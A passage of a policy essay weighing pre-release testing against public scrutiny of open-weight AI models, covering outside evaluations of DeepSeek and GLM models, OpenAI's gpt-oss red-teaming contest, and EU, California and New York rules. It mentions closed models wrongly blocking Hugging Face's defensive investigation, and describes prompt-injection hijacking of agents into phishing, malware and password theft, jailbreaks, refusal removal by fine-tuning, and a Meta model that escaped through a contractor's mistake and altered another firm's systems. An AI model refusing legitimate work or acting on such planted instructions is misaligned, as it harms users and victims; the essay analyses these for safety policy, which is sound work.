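Three of the framework's eight contributors worked for Z.ai, which also affects how far readers can rely on the framework's account of GLM-5.3. The framework presents the release as a practical example of staged access and states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its source for this is Z.ai's statement on X from 14 August, when the evaluations were still under way. That statement can show what the company planned, but not whether it finished the evaluations or what they found.

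The framework is also weaker on publication than on analysis. It calls for testing and full auditor access before release, but it allows developers to publish the documentation at the same time as the weights and does not explicitly require them to publish the results of hostile fine-tuning. A company could follow it closely and still give the public no chance to object before the weights are released. The framework consists of recommendations and includes no pledge by Z.ai to apply them to its next model.

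## Whether public scrutiny after release can replace reporting before it

Z.ai published no safety results with the weights of GLM-5.3, but anyone with enough hardware could then test the model. Some supporters of open weights think this public scrutiny protects people better than a developer's own report. If they are right, an incomplete report on release day matters much less, because outsiders will soon supply what it leaves out.

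### What open weights offer to testers

An outsider who tests a closed model can usually only send it prompts and read the answers. The developer can change the model partway through or close the tester's account, and the tester may not know whether the model or a separate filter blocked a request. Someone with the weights can retrain the model, study its internal processing and repeat an experiment years later without the developer's permission. Far more people can do this than a developer could invite.

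A closed model's safeguards can stop outsiders from measuring what it can do. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tried to run a hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7, but the model refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The refusals are a good sign for the model's safeguards, but they also meant that the test gave the public no independent measure of how much the model could help someone who got past those safeguards.

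Open models can also help defenders directly. According to CBS News, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it.

A developer's report also covers only the problems the developer thought to look for. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery before its GPT-4o update. A large and varied group of outsiders is more likely to try something the developer never considered, and their findings can improve the next model even if they come too late for this one.

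### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang shared an open letter defending open weights, signed by 25 companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, as PPC Land reports, and more than 270 by 3 August. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell chips, host open models or build products on them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also signed, although both offer mostly closed models.

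Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) presents openness as possibly one of the most important paths to safety. Its signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, a broad community can find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. Defenders also need models comparable to those attackers use.

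The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights. That position is compatible with asking developers to report fully before release. A year before it signed the letter, OpenAI tested gpt-oss with hostile fine-tuning and published the results alongside the weights.

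The signatories also want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". This is harder to reconcile with their admission about control, because protections introduced only after harm occurs come too late to control the copies already in circulation.

The comparison with open-source software is limited in a similar way, because someone who downloaded a model to build malware does not want a safer version, whereas almost everyone who runs a web server wants its maintainers' fixes.

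### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July, partly because some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control.

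He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In his example from biology, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. Public scrutiny could reveal that a model has this ability, but attackers would find out at the same time as everyone else.

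The letter's case for defenders is stronger in cybersecurity, where they can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Even there, they may get a head start from closed models. The UK AI Security Institute found that the leading open models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. Defenders with access to those closed models can use that time to prepare, while other defenders have to wait for the open models, as attackers do.

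Amodei wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He would use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous, so his proposal doesn't require more of open developers than of closed ones. He also asks for testing rather than a public report. He and the signatories agree that a developer cannot take weights back and that models should be evaluated. They disagree about whether evaluation must come before release, which depends on how much outsiders can find afterwards and what anyone can do about it.

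### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a study of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. By then R1 had been public for more than eight months, R1-0528 for four months and V3.1 for about six weeks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that the testers ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's service.

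One set of tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

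R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models even though V3.1 was newer, so newer models are not always safer. DeepSeek had released all three before it could learn anything from this study.

The testers were not neutral. In the same announcement, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Because the weights are public, other laboratories can check the government's findings by running similar tests, though they cannot repeat the private benchmarks. An advantage of openness is that nobody has to trust either DeepSeek or the US government.

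DeepSeek could not correct the copies already in use. Downloads of its models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January, so the findings reached many more users than they would have then. A company using R1-0528 to handle its email could still protect itself by limiting what the agent was allowed to do or switching to another model.

### Six outside tests of GLM-5.2

Outsiders were much faster to examine GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Within nine days, two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found that it performed as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

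Later tests produced less dramatic results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI reached the same conclusion on its narrower hacking tasks, as did the security company Irregular, whose tests also included longer attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often started the longer attacks well but never completed one.

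This is a strong example of public scrutiny. Three organisations using different tests reached nearly the same answer, which is more convincing than Z.ai's own account of its model could have been.

Outside testers learned less about GLM-5.2's safeguards. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused any of CAISI's ten practical tasks that involved building an attack. SaferAI, which published its results in early August, reported no refusals on its hacking tasks. These findings are consistent if the model reacts to malicious wording rather than to the work itself, which is roughly how CAISI interpreted its own results.

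The two findings are harder to reconcile on biology. SaferAI again reported no refusals, whereas CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. CAISI keeps its questions private, so readers cannot tell whether they explain the difference.

CAISI also did not remove the model's trained refusals or retrain the model as an attacker might, although it could have done either because it ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. It acknowledges that its results therefore show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. Full access to the model is the main advantage that open weights give testers, but this well-equipped government body did not use it for the most important test.

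Z.ai may have learned from these findings. It announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after CAISI published its assessment, and said it had added safeguards against malicious requests. Supporters of public scrutiny would expect this sequence, but Z.ai attributed its caution to the new model's unexpected skill, not to outside tests of the old one. The new safeguards also did not change the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already had.

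### The gpt-oss-20b contest

OpenAI invited public scrutiny of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, the day it released the weights. It opened a contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five findings, with reproducible evidence. The contest attracted more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Holistic AI, one of the winners, says in a press release that ten teams won.

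Far more people examined the models after release than the three outside reviewers OpenAI consulted beforehand. They also gave extra attention to the smaller model, which OpenAI had left out of its hostile fine-tuning.

According to Durner, a contestant who spoke at the closing workshop, two other entrants found that the model could mistake text from a user for its own reasoning about its rules. They used their full access to examine the model's internal activity and look for the cause, which would have been impossible through an ordinary chat service. The weakness also affected o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI could therefore use the discovery to protect everyone using o4-mini, but it could not fix the gpt-oss copies in which the entrants had found the weakness.

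Public findings need checking too. Durner later corrected one of his results because a mistake in the baseline had reversed the direction of the change. He published the prompts and code so that others could repeat the work.

*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices* (Weedon, 2025) describes the contest as part of a trend of evaluating models alongside rapid product releases. OpenAI had already tested gpt-oss thoroughly, so it was not using the contest to avoid that work. But because the contest came after the release, no finding, however serious, could affect the decision to publish the weights.

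| Model | Outside test | Time from release to public results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | CAISI | More than 8 months |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Graphistry and Semgrep | 9 days or less |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 days |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | About 7 weeks |
| gpt-oss-20b | Public contest | Entries closed after 3 weeks |

### Who can act on a finding

Public scrutiny after release can reveal a model's faults, but it doesn't restore the developer's control over the weights. How much the knowledge helps depends largely on whom the fault harms. When an agent can be hijacked, the victim is the person or company running it, who has a strong reason to add protections after learning of the problem. But someone running a model that helps people build weapons may want that help.

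In the earlier invented example, s (the share of the harm that later action cannot avert) was 1 with open weights, so the developer could accept at most a 1% chance that the model was dangerous. If outsiders find a hijacking fault and companies' repairs avert half of the harm, s falls to 0.5 and the limit rises to 2%. If the danger is instead help with biological weapons, s stays close to 1 however quickly outsiders publish their findings, because an attacker with a private copy will not repair it.

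Hosting companies can help with both kinds of fault, but only on their own servers. A company that runs GLM-5.2 for customers could respond to CAISI's findings by filtering biology questions and monitoring accounts used to build attacks.

Public scrutiny after release also depends on the developer responding to what outsiders find. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and obtained instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. According to CBS News, Mindgard alerted Moonshot but received no answer. Moonshot could not have changed the copies already downloaded, but it could have fixed its own service and warned others hosting the model.

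Scrutiny can also ease fears. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would significantly accelerate threats. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with a joint American and British test of Kimi K3, which did not run code of its choosing, the most severe outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. This result is a good reason not to treat every large open model as an emergency, but it is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai found to be considerably better at such work than Kimi K3.

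### The cost of testing the largest models

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but few can afford to run the largest ones. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from people's practical access to it. Access depends on money, hardware, technical skill and how useful the released material is. For example, poor documentation can limit research even when the weights are free.

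They estimate that running the largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 at early 2025 prices, excluding servers. Running the model at its original numerical precision raises this to $300,000. The equivalent for DeepSeek v3 is about $256,000. Inkling has more than twice as many parameters as that Llama model, although compression reduces the hardware it needs.

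Retraining costs more. Full fine-tuning of the Llama model needs 3.25 terabytes of memory, according to Solaiman and colleagues. An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes, so a tester would need 41 of them, which would cost just over $1 million to buy. Renting processors for a few weeks is much cheaper, and some methods retrain only a small part of a model. One such method removed a Llama 2 model's refusals for less than $200.

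A university group can show cheaply that a model's refusals can be removed, but it will struggle to find out how much a well-funded attacker could get from the model through months of specialised training. The developer already has the processors, staff and training software, so it is much better placed to find out. High costs also hold back attackers, but an attacker needs to find only one of the many possible faults that a tester has to look for.

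Outside evaluators also have limited attention. GLM-5.2 received at least six outside evaluations within about seven weeks, probably because it was the strongest open model of its time. A weaker or less famous model may get none, and nobody could properly test each of the thousands of altered versions on Hugging Face.

### Testing what a developer has claimed

Outsiders learn more from testing a model when its developer has made specific claims about it. DeepSeek's technical report gave scores suggesting that V4 Pro was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 on benchmarks it had chosen in advance and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private programming test that no developer could have prepared for,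 V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Because DeepSeek had published its own comparison, the programming result showed not only that V4 Pro was worse at programming but also that readers should treat the company's comparison with caution.

Outside testers can also use a developer's published results to check their own setup. Before relying on its GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to make sure it was running the model correctly. It also found that scores on mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10% when it left out the instructions Z.ai recommended. If a safety test is equally sensitive to the setup, a tester without the developer's documentation could miss a fault that affects ordinary users, or report one that doesn't.

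Z.ai had published claims about coding but none about hacking, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI's tests in those areas could not show whether Z.ai had known about the problems, underestimated them or never looked for them. OpenAI reported in the gpt-oss model card how well the models resisted jailbreaks and followed conflicting instructions, so contestants could compare their findings with the company's. A full report before release therefore makes later scrutiny more useful, which gives developers who rely on outside testers another reason to write one.

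### Giving testers access before the public

A developer could get many of these benefits earlier by letting outsiders test the model before release. OpenAI did this on a small scale when METR and others reviewed its gpt-oss method, and Z.ai gave selected partners early access to GLM-5.3.

The GLM-5.2 case suggests that a useful test might take about three weeks. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days after the weights came out and published it nine days later. If CAISI had received the model three weeks before release, Z.ai would have known in time that the safeguards did not stop people from building attacks, and could have tried to improve them or warned hosting companies. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would have been too short for such an assessment, unless the testers had started before the announcement.

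Early testers also need to be able to retrain the model. The developer can let them do this on its own servers, or give the model files to a few organisations with good security. It cannot expect the files to stay private if it gives them to hundreds of teams. The first LLaMA leaked after Meta shared it with researchers. OpenAI could have run much of its contest on a hosted version of gpt-oss-20b before release, but entrants who wanted to study the model's internal activity would have needed special access.

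A small group also lets the developer again influence who tests the model and what they may publish. Government testers depend less on the company, and they can get unusually deep access to closed models too. CAISI, for instance, tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview with the safeguards around the models switched off. But a Chinese company may not want to give its unreleased weights to an American agency, particularly one whose announcements promote American AI. Amodei thinks testing has to be global to work and that China might cooperate on biological weapons, where its interests overlap with everyone else's.

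The developer could reduce some of these problems by letting testers publish their findings without its approval and committing in advance to delay the release if they report a serious fault. Some faults will still take thousands of users and many months to find. But early access lets the developer learn about the faults skilled people can find in three weeks while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

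## What the law asks of open-weight developers before release

Most of the developers discussed so far decided for themselves what to test before publishing weights and when to report the results. The European Union and California already limit that freedom for some models, and New York will do so from January 2027. None of their laws bans open weights. The EU requires less of companies that publish ordinary open models than of companies that keep similar models closed, but its requirements for the most powerful models are roughly the same whether they are open or closed. California and New York apply the same rules to open and closed models.

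### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, which is typical for a model with a billion parameters.

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out four duties for a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The company must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the authorities that documentation on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

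A company that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the documentation for the authorities or for companies building on the model. It still has to provide the copyright policy and the summary of its training data, because people can learn little about that data from the weights.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions already makes a model highly transparent. The second reason is weak for safety. A hospital could study the weights for months without learning whether the developer had tested the model against hostile fine-tuning. The instructions must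 describe the model's capabilities and limitations, but an exempt developer doesn't have to report its safety tests. Nor does it have to write a document meant for companies using the model, which must supply the filters and monitoring that a closed developer would have provided.

Many models that people call open do not qualify for the lighter documentation requirements. The European Commission (2025) rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users, but accepts proportionate safety restrictions based on objective criteria. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, which requires certain large hosting businesses to pass a security review, could be accepted or rejected. If it were rejected, Z.ai would have to provide more documentation because it had tried to keep some control over copies of the model.

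The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. According to Recital 112 of the Act, this notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because the necessary measures may be harder to carry out after release. This is the argument from irreversibility, although the deadline is the same for closed models.

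The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Omnibus left the open-source exemption unchanged. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models.

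### What the Code of Practice requires

Companies can show that they meet the duties for systemic-risk models by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text, which Zacherl helped to draft. A company that has signed the safety chapter must complete a full risk assessment and conclude that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, before it places a model on the market. The assessment always covers weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

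The company must also write a Model Report for the AI Office, with its reasons for going ahead, all the relevant test results, and at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, and the second risk matters far more for an open-weight model.

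Several general provisions are stricter in practice for open-weight developers. A developer must take its method of release into account when choosing safeguards, and those safeguards must withstand attacks that include fine-tuning. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers they have in mind. An open-weight developer could hardly meet this standard without adversarial fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, twice as long as Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3.

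Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the company cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The second exception applies only if the model's benchmark scores are no higher than the earlier model's and no change in safeguards would materially raise the risk. Equal scores would therefore not exempt a company from outside testing when it publishes the weights of a model it had run as a closed service, at least if the service had relied on filters and monitoring.

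A few provisions of the Code mention downloadable weights. One gives an example of a safeguard in which the company withholds the weights at first while offering other forms of access. Another ends the duty to protect weights from theft once the company publishes them, and lifts it for any model less capable than one that people can already download. A company may also publish the weights as a way of giving independent testers access. These provisions reflect how publication changes what a company can do, but none requires more testing or an earlier report on the grounds that the release is final.

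The deadline for the Model Report is the clearest weakness. The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model reaches the market, so officials may first read it on release day. A company acting in good faith can also delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it promptly supplies an interim one. The interim report must justify the decision to release but can leave out the detailed test results. If officials later find a serious mistake in those results, the company can suspend a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

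The public may see even less, because companies have to publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for publishing it.

The European Commission lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral among the Code's signatories, though xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to PPC Land, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act if they place models on the EU market, but they have to show compliance another way.

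### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. If its annual revenue is $500 million or less, the report needs only basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A company with higher revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a model card or system card.

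SB 53 has no separate reporting rule for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which plainly includes offering the weights for download. Unlike the EU, California therefore guarantees the public a report by release day. But the law lets developers publish the report at the same time as the weights, which is too late for anyone who wants to object to the release.

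When Meta released Muse Spark Open, California law required it to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by 15 October if the model was above the state's threshold. Meta could still delay the full evaluation report, and it did.

The law may affect open weights more through its requirement that companies with revenue above $500 million publish a safety framework and follow it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Meta has promised in its policy to test a frontier model by retraining it in dangerous fields before publishing the weights. If Meta skipped that test for a model covered by SB 53, it could be breaking the law. However, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

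SB 53 also includes a limited marginal-risk test. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot dismiss the risk from dangerous instructions because an earlier open model already gives them. This prevents each release from raising the baseline for the next, at least for information.

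The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further, prohibiting a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have mattered most for open weights, because a developer can obey it only before releasing them. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and a transparency report due by deployment. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Faster reporting helps officials warn potential victims, but it doesn't help them recover released weights.

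The revenue limit in both states makes sense as relief for small companies, but it is poorly suited to releases that can't be reversed. A start-up with little revenue can publish the weights of a very capable model without summarising any risk assessment, and those weights are as hard to recall as Meta's.

### Legal duties over copies the developer does not hold

The EU and the American states impose duties that continue after release. The table shows what remains of these duties once a developer has published the weights.

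| Duty | What the developer can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Watch its own service, public forums, software repositories and known malware | See what people do on private computers |
| Report serious incidents | Report those it hears about | Detect most of them itself |
| Correct faults | Publish a new version and warn users | Change the copies people already have |
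| Withdraw or recall | Take down its own files and ask hosts to do the same | Disable or collect private copies |

The Code's monitoring rules suit open weights fairly well. A company must watch how people use the model in the company's own products, and to monitor use elsewhere it can choose from methods such as reading public forums, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But under the Code, monitoring lasts only until the model is no longer available on the market. If a company took down its weights because they were dangerous, and hosts removed the other public copies, its duty to monitor could end while people still used private copies.

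The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents start when the developer learns that its model was involved. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline is five days. The operator of a hosted model might find the evidence in its own logs, but the publisher of open weights may have to wait for a victim or the police to identify the model, if they ever do.

Recall is the hardest duty to apply to open weights. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 3*, in the same edition, defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company cannot do any of this to weights on someone else's computer. The Commission could reasonably ask it to take down its own files and contact hosting platforms, but that would not be a recall in the ordinary sense. For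 a recall power to work on open weights, the Commission has to use it before publication.

The person who makes a dangerous version of an open model may owe no safety duties. The European Commission normally treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this. The Commission set this limit because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is a good legal argument for testing the model after hostile fine-tuning. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the altered model to hurt people.

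### The dispute over federal review

In 2024 the NTIA recommended that the US government decide which models to test before developers make the weights widely available. President Trump ordered a voluntary federal review in June 2026, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the secretive programme seems to exclude all open-weight models, whether American or Chinese. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. The campaign began as a response to proposed restrictions on Chinese models.

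MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaigners that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he objects to exempting open models from review. His best example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that reached the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after making the model publicly available. Meta was already planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt that version from the same testing.

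Opponents reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because criminals will remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them through a commercial service. This is only partly convincing, since the service's operator can close the account. A better answer is that reviewers should test the model without its safeguards. If the model is harmless without them, it doesn't matter that criminals can remove them. If it is dangerous, the government finds out while the developer can still withhold the weights.

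MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail, and compares critics of such a ban to people who say that gun control disarms only the law-abiding. He points out that most users depend on hosting platforms and cloud companies, which American law can reach. A ban after publication would probably work about as well as removal from the main hosting sites does now, hindering casual misuse much more than a determined attacker. A ban before publication could work against everyone except people who steal the weights, but only for developers the United States can reach.

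That limit matters because many leading open models are Chinese. MacCarthy suggests requiring every model to undergo a safety review before it can enter the American market, which would also give the United States something to offer in talks with China. A Chinese developer could still ignore the requirement and publish its weights at home.

MacCarthy asks for open models to get the same review as closed ones, not a stricter one. Even that would be a large change, because open models, the only ones that developers cannot withdraw, appear to be exempt.

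### Export controls after publication

The US government already has one strong power over release, the export-control directive it used against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sending the same order to a company about to publish weights would effectively prohibit publication, because nobody can keep foreigners from using a public download.

The order would achieve far less if it came a week later. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, because the developer no longer controls the weights. The obvious candidates are the hosting platforms and cloud companies that MacCarthy names. The government has some leverage over a model the size of Inkling, because most people would have to rent processors to run it, but very little over a model that runs on a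 laptop.

American export rules generally do not cover technology that anyone can freely obtain. A government that wanted to restrict weights after publication might therefore have to change the rules or regulate services that run the model. Either would take time, and copies would continue to spread in the meantime.

### Exemption or stricter duties

Supporters of exemptions have a good case for small models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models can apply from about a billion parameters, and a university group that publishes such a model for research may have no lawyers and no income from it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others. Treating them alike would burden many harmless projects. The paper also cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about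 2.2% to national economies in the long run, though it acknowledges that evidence about open-weight AI itself is limited.

The argument that openness already informs users is much weaker, as the missing safety results for GLM-5.3 show. A developer could summarise its safety tests in a few pages, or admit in a sentence that it has done none. The EU could require this of exempt developers without requiring full technical documentation.

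The EU's exemption also covers a hundredfold range of computing power, from 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, and that range may grow. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected the chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They suggested, among other options, that the Commission raise the threshold. If it did, closed models below the new threshold would still need documentation, while open ones would become exempt, however hard they were to withdraw.

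Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose release in tiers instead. Developers could share more capable models under suitable conditions, and would restrict or withhold a model if there was a credible threat of misuse. Full openness would require evidence that the risks were manageable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer before release, which none of the three laws clearly does for the public. The proposal would also need agreed tests and someone with authority to judge them, and Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

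No legislature has adopted the lower danger thresholds for open weights that Tse and colleagues recommend. A more modest change would keep the existing thresholds but move the reporting deadline earlier. For models with systemic risk, the EU could require the full Model Report several weeks before anyone publishes the weights, and keep the 15-day extension for closed models. California and New York could do the same with their transparency reports. An open-weight developer would run the same tests and write the same report as a closed competitor, but officials could read it before the release became irreversible, and in the two states the public could too.
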